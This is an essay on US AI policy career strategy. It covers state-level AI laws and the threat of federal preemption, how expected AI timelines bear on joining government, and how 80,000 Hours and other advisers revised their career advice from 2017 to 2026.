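State government jobs offer some of the authority of federal ones after a much shorter wait. *The US AI policy landscape* points out that state staffs are small and short of technical expertise, so one capable person can have unusual influence. Single-party control in many states also removes some of the vetoes that stop bills in Congress. However, many legislatures meet for only a few months a year, some jobs last only for the session, and contacts in one state may be of little use elsewhere.

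It is also hard to predict which state will matter. The guide recommended California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, but Illinois then passed the strictest audit rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more states, so more openings should follow.

The largest risk is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump instead ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

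The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new rules on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, but she hasn't released the full text and Obernolte hasn't endorsed the changes. Trump could also veto it.

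States sometimes back down on AI laws before a court or Congress forces them to. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. In Utah, a bill on AI safety plans died after the White House told the state Senate's leader that it was "unfixable". The Republican who wrote it, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to bring the bill back. Elected lawmakers like him are freer than staffers to defy their party in public.

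*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI". How much such a freeze would harm a state career depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. It could remove the whole reason for someone who expects automated research by 2029 to join a statehouse in 2027. Someone planning for 2040 would lose three years out of thirteen, and could spend them learning how the state enforces its existing laws.

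Work on an overridden law may not be wasted, either. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold used by California and by Utah's failed bill. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so companies may follow those states' rules everywhere until Congress acts.

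### Which route suits which arrival date

If companies automate AI research by about 2029, newcomers should usually prefer work outside government or a job with a lawmaker. An applicant to a federal agency could spend much of the remaining time waiting to hear back and learning the job. Advocates can join a campaign already under way, and the state bills went from introduction to a governor's desk in under ten months. The 2027 legislative sessions therefore matter more under this forecast than the 2030 sessions. People who already hold useful government posts should stay in them, because only insiders can act within days.

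If transformative AI arrives between 2029 and the mid-2030s, neither route has a clear advantage, and the best plan is probably to use both. A new president will fill roughly 4,000 political posts from January 2029. By then the 23-year-old could have two years' experience at a think tank and a senior colleague willing to bring her into government if their side wins. She might also prefer to help enforce the state laws, since Illinois will need officials who can judge the quality of its first audits.

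The case for working inside government is strongest if transformative AI arrives after the mid-2030s and officials still make the important decisions. Someone who had joined by then would have the rank, clearance and trust that outsiders lack, even if she had spent some of the years in between outside government.

Leaving government is usually easier than entering it, as the later jobs of Biden's AI staff suggest. Entering is most realistic for American citizens who know a subject that an office needs, have a colleague there to vouch for them and haven't campaigned against the party in charge. Starting in Congress also helps, since Washington employers often value three years there above three years at a think tank, according to *The US AI policy landscape*. If the 23-year-old gets offers from both in January 2027, she can take the congressional job and still move to a think tank later.

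If most federal offices won't hire someone because of their citizenship or a long record of partisan advocacy, they should choose a job outside government for what they can achieve there, not as preparation for a government post they may never get.

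## How career advisers have changed their recommendations, 2017 to 2026

Much of the published advice on AI policy careers comes from the charity 80,000 Hours, which has revised its recommendations several times since 2017. Throughout that time it has recommended government work to people who suit it, but it has become keener on jobs that involve AI straight away and less keen on long preparation. It was already warning against starting at the bottom of the civil service in July 2023, so that warning may not be a response to short timelines, although it looks like one.

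### 2017: build skills until the field knows what to ask for

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote an early guide for the charity, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Wiblin (2017) described it as "recently launched" on 6 June of that year in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. Brundage recommended research to people with the skills for it, because advocates had few good proposals to promote. He advised people who wanted to carry out policy to "gradually aim for higher and more relevant positions" in government and to be ready to move when power changed hands.

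Brundage didn't give a date for advanced AI. He described a common view that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term, but he couldn't rule out sudden advances. He told readers to consider a range of scenarios instead of one forecast, and urged them to question a 2016 White House report's claim that the government should do the same things today whatever its time horizon.

He expected it to be years before practicing long-term AI policy, as opposed to researching it, became especially critical. People without credentials could so spend the next few years acquiring them. But he also thought a newcomer might rise very quickly because so few people knew the subject, and he advised applying for key jobs as soon as they opened.

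Later that year, Carrick Flynn, at the same institute, also advised readers to build skills and be ready to mobilise, but for a different reason. He thought nobody yet knew which policies to support, such as whether to back a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents. A mistake would be hard to undo, since few lawmakers would reverse a law at the request of the same people who had just lobbied for it. For most readers, preparing meant graduate school, internships and then influential posts, especially in the US federal government, even if their chances of getting one were low.

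Flynn's reason for waiting would no longer have applied once researchers had proposals worth passing, however far away transformative AI was. His post is now labeled "No longer endorsed".

### 2019 to 2023: government as a good default

In 2019, 80,000 Hours published *Working in US AI policy* and hired a specialist, Niel Bowerman, to advise Americans who wanted to follow it. Its staff had interviewed three senior officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and some outside advisers and AI researchers.

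In its July 2023 revision of the article, 80,000 Hours called government careers "a good default option" even without AI. Officials control a lot of money per decision-maker, can work on preventing pandemics or wars between great powers, and have reasonable prospects if they leave. These reasons don't depend on when transformative AI arrives.

The charity also wanted perhaps 200 people to build the expertise, because it guessed that at least 20 senior offices would deal with advanced AI and that about one entrant in ten would reach a senior role. The estimate assumes that entrants would have time to be promoted.

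80,000 Hours gave no probability or date for the arrival of transformative AI. It expected AI to transform many industries "in the coming decades", though it thought the long-term effects might matter for decisions soon. It warned that people take a long time to reach influential positions in government, and that they would need to be in one when the key decisions were made. So the charity accepted the first premise of the case against spending ten years working up to such a position, but did not say whether transformative AI was likely to arrive before then.

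The charity also warned that an official might be in the wrong department when it mattered, since nobody could predict which one would control AI. It added that governments had a poor record on international problems such as climate change. It thought most people who worked on AI policy would probably have little social impact, but recommended the path because a few might have a great deal. It also suggested focusing on futures in which AGI arrives abruptly, because one person's work might matter most there. Levin's leverage weights apply similar reasoning to early arrival.

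The 2023 summary differs from the 2019 one in a few words. In 2019, there was "a chance" that the path would lead to little impact, and people could build careers in roles that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant policy. The 2023 version changed "a chance" to "a significant chance" and dropped "one day". ChatGPT had come out in between, so the editors may have felt that the work was no longer for the distant future, but they may only have been tidying the prose.

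The 2023 version ranked a policy or research job at a leading AI company first among several ways to start, ahead of fellowships that place people in government. 80,000 Hours preferred these companies because they mattered more to AI in the short term and had fewer senior staff to share the influence. Campos had also preferred work on companies a few months earlier, but his reason was that AGI might arrive before 2030.

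Further down the list, the charity wrote that for many people, one of the best routes was a prestigious master's degree followed by a federal job. It generally advised against entry-level executive branch jobs, because promotion from them was very difficult and a degree would let people start higher. The 23-year-old's plan to take a degree before joining the civil service is close to what 80,000 Hours recommended three years ago.

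Also in 2023, 80,000 Hours reviewed AI governance careers more broadly and described three ways to work in government. A person could join at a fairly low level and climb, specialise in a subject such as AI while moving in and out of government, or take a post because they saw a chance to do something useful immediately. The charity did not "generally recommend planning on" the third.

It thought that people early in their careers should build career capital and use it when an opportunity came, perhaps "in the coming years and decades", rather than aim for a particular high-impact job. It made an exception for anyone who could start by working directly on AI, for instance with a lawmaker who focused on it. It knew of few openings in advocacy, because there was not yet a large public movement to regulate AI.

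### 2024 and 2025: AGI by 2030 and a new administration

Seven years after his first guide, Brundage put less weight on formal credentials. *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers* (Brundage, 2024) recommended good writing, fluency in the field's jargon and hands-on experiments with AI, according to a bibliography's summary. He described work in government and industry as bringing people close to decisions and new technology but leaving them somewhat less free to publish.

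In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its new effort into helping the transition to AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff now thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago". They also believed there was still time to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled. In the announcement, they suggested that readers check whether their plans matched their own timelines and consider work that would have an impact sooner.

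This is the clearest case of an adviser changing course because of AI timelines. However, the charity was deciding which subjects to cover, and its announcement gave no new advice on whether to take a master's or join an agency. The charity also called its new strategy a bet that might not succeed.

Around the beginning of March 2025, the charity 80,000 Hours answered a federal employee in *Ask a career advisor* who had to decide at once whether to stay while the new administration was "trying to dismantle" the government. The employee had almost four years' experience in AI policy but wasn't in a leadership position, and had doubted they could achieve much even before the cuts. They were considering moving to the Department of Agriculture or leaving government for four years.

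The adviser, Laura, thought staying "could be worth it" because US policy was possibly the most important way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in the near future, and the government had few people who understood those risks. If others left, there would be even fewer. She was less keen on the Department of Agriculture, which she didn't expect to be more stable. If the job became unbearable, the employee could try RAND, the Brookings Institution or the Secure AI Project, though other departing officials might be applying there too.

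In her view, the political turmoil made the job harder to keep but more valuable to hold. Short timelines strengthen that argument, because a replacement hired in 2026 would need time to learn what this employee already knew. She expected conditions to stabilise gradually, which was too hopeful about 2025, when most of the AI experts hired under Biden lost or left their jobs. But the government was hiring again by March 2026.

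In the same column, a student feared that AGI would arrive within three years and make a degree pointless. Laura advised finishing the degree, partly because AI progress might stall, but advised against collecting credentials for their own sake. She suggested practising skills that people would be slower to hand over to AI, such as strategic thinking and building relationships.

### 2026: start sooner, but not at the bottom

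As of October 2026, 80,000 Hours still rated US government careers "recommended" on its main page about the path. It generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who have built up a lot of relevant career capital elsewhere or are already fairly senior civil servants. The page does not mention when AGI might arrive.

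The warning is therefore much the same as in 2023, but the advice on what to do instead has changed. The charity still considers policy master's degrees particularly useful in Washington, but its list of next steps for people who need career capital doesn't include one. The charity recommends writing publicly about AI policy, getting to know people, working on a campaign, applying for fellowships and internships, and gaining AI expertise through jobs, research, courses or technical degrees.

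Benjamin Todd went further in May 2026. He told Qureshi that people were in demand in operations, communications, policy and government, and that it was "very possible" to get into such roles "in just a couple of months", even without a background in AI. He suggested starting with 11 essential readings and a short course, choosing a type of work, and asking employers what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. The next steps he suggested were to apply widely and produce a piece of work to show.

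The average federal hire takes 98 days, so someone who applied for an ordinary agency job on the day she heard the interview would probably still be waiting after a couple of months. Todd's claim is more plausible for think tanks, advocacy groups and perhaps congressional offices with a vacancy. It also covers only getting a job, and a new recruit might wait much longer before her advice affected a decision.

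Todd and Qureshi also recommended a new guide by Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, on getting into AI safety in three months. Beard thinks people from many backgrounds can do it if they are efficient and driven. He suggests starting with a couple of dozen hours of reading, enough to discuss the main problems for half an hour with someone in the field. He then advises trying small projects over a weekend or a few evenings, talking to people who do the work, publishing something, and applying for jobs and fellowships. He suggests sending about a quarter of the applications to dream jobs, half to jobs in the person's main area of interest, and most of the rest to safer jobs that teach useful skills.

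Beard's evidence is that almost all of his advisees who found work in AI safety had followed these steps, but he doesn't say how many followed them and didn't find work. He also warns that people without much relevant experience might first need a year in another job, such as congressional staffing. That brings his estimate closer to the one to three years that 80,000 Hours elsewhere tells early-career people to expect if they don't get a job or fellowship right away. The 23-year-old should probably plan on one to three years, since finding a job in three months would be lucky.

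| Year | Adviser | Recommended first step | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Brundage | Research if qualified; otherwise a few years of learning and experience | Few good proposals exist, and policy practice won't become critical for years |
| 2017 | Flynn | Graduate school, internships, then influential posts | Nobody yet knows which policies to support |
| 2019, revised 2023 | 80,000 Hours | AI company job, fellowship, or a top degree before a federal job | Promotion from entry level is very difficult |
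| 2023 | 80,000 Hours | General career capital, not a particular high-impact job | Opportunities will come later, and nobody knows where |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Stay in a federal AI job if it is bearable | The government has few people who understand AI |
| May 2026 | Todd, interviewed by Qureshi | A crash course, then applications within months | AI research may soon be automated, and many kinds of people are needed |
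| 2026 | Beard | Reading, small projects and applications over three months | Advisees who found work did this |
| October 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Fellowship, campaign or public writing, not a low-level civil service job | Senior roles take a long time to reach |

### How much came from timelines and how much from politics

80,000 Hours said outright that timelines were a main reason for its 2025 decision to focus on AGI. Todd's advice to hurry is also based on timelines, since he put weight on forecasts that AI research might be automated by the end of 2028. The same view probably helped push the policy master's off the list of next steps, but this is an inference. The charity may simply have written a shorter page, or decided that after the 2025 cuts a federal job was a less attractive reward for two years of study.

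By 2026, political changes had made some recommendations impossible to follow, regardless of a reader's views on AI. Brundage's 2017 guide and the 2023 version of the US article both suggested the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the Trump administration has closed. Brundage also named the US Digital Service as a place where a person might influence research, but the Department of Government Efficiency has since absorbed it.

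80,000 Hours now lists low job security among the main drawbacks of government work, probably also because of the 2025 cuts. Its 2023 review warned of stress, long hours, modest pay and slow promotion. The current page doesn't mention the cuts, so this is again an inference, and congressional jobs were insecure long before 2025.

Politics also seems to have affected the advice on state government. Brundage advised treating most state jobs as a way to gain experience, with exceptions for places like California that might set an example. 80,000 Hours now thinks state work can be important in its own right, because states move quickly and there is less competition. Both reasons matter more to someone with short timelines. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models while Congress has not, which gives advisers a reason to recommend state work however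 soon they expect transformative AI.

A third cause, independent of the other two, is the growth of the field. Beard's figure for AI safety is about 3,000% in eight years, so newcomers can approach far more employers and fellowships. The field also has proposals to work on. Flynn told people to wait because they didn't know what to ask for, but someone who joined a campaign in Illinois in 2026 could ask for annual independent audits. Advisers would therefore have less reason than in 2017 to keep newcomers in graduate school, even if everyone still expected transformative AI in 2050.

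More jobs don't necessarily make it easier to get in, because the number of applicants has grown too. In *Ask a career advisor*, Laura warned of this problem at think tanks in 2025.

### Advisers who changed less, and critics on both sides

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has mostly added to its advice and programmes rather than replacing them. It runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website that explains how Congress, think tanks and agencies work and how people get into them. 80,000 Hours still sends readers there for guidance on security clearances, networking and jobs for foreign nationals. In 2026, Horizon started an accelerated fellowship for experienced people while still recruiting for its regular one, which can last two years. Horizon has good reason to keep both, because it serves 23-year-olds as well as former officials with clearances.

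Some advisers think the shift has gone too far. In July 2026, Ord objected to blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. An adviser at 80,000 Hours itself has argued that timelines should rarely decide whether someone does a PhD. Both think a large difference in impact or personal fit can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

A commenter on the 2025 announcement by 80,000 Hours valued the organisation's advice for people who didn't share its view of AI, and feared that newer projects couldn't quickly replace it. She argued that if transformative AI were only five years away, the world would also need people who had spent their careers on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work. She was not writing about policy careers, but her argument applies to them, since a government facing an AI emergency in 2030 would need officials who had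 started learning about nuclear command or disease surveillance long before.

A member of staff replied that the website didn't fully reflect the urgency they thought was warranted, and that this had troubled them. The announcement also thanked people who had pressed the charity on whether its plans matched its beliefs about timelines. Both statements support critics who think the change came late. In late 2022, Campos had argued for planning around AGI before 2030, but in July 2023 the charity was still telling many readers that a master's and a federal job was one of their best routes.

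How late the advice was depends on when a reader acted on it. Someone who began a two-year master's in autumn 2019 would have graduated in mid-2021, while the Biden administration was assembling the people who wrote the chip controls. Someone who began in autumn 2023 would have graduated in mid-2025, after agencies had dismissed many of their newest staff. Someone who started a three-year law degree that same autumn would have finished in mid-2026, when agencies were hiring again and Washington was alarmed about AI. The 2025 graduate was unlucky because of an election, which even a perfect forecast of AGI would not have predicted.

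The advisers also had less independent evidence than the number of guides suggests. The notes to *Working in US AI policy* acknowledge help from Flynn, Brundage, Ben Buchanan, who later worked on the chip controls, and Remco Zwetsloot, who later cofounded Horizon. Most of these people knew one another. 80,000 Hours disclosed that its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and Horizon's first fellows. When several of these advisers recommended the same route, they were drawing on the same set of experiences. Someone choosing a route in 2026 could also ask people outside that circle, such as a committee's staff director or an agency's hiring manager, whether they would hire her now or only after she has the degree.
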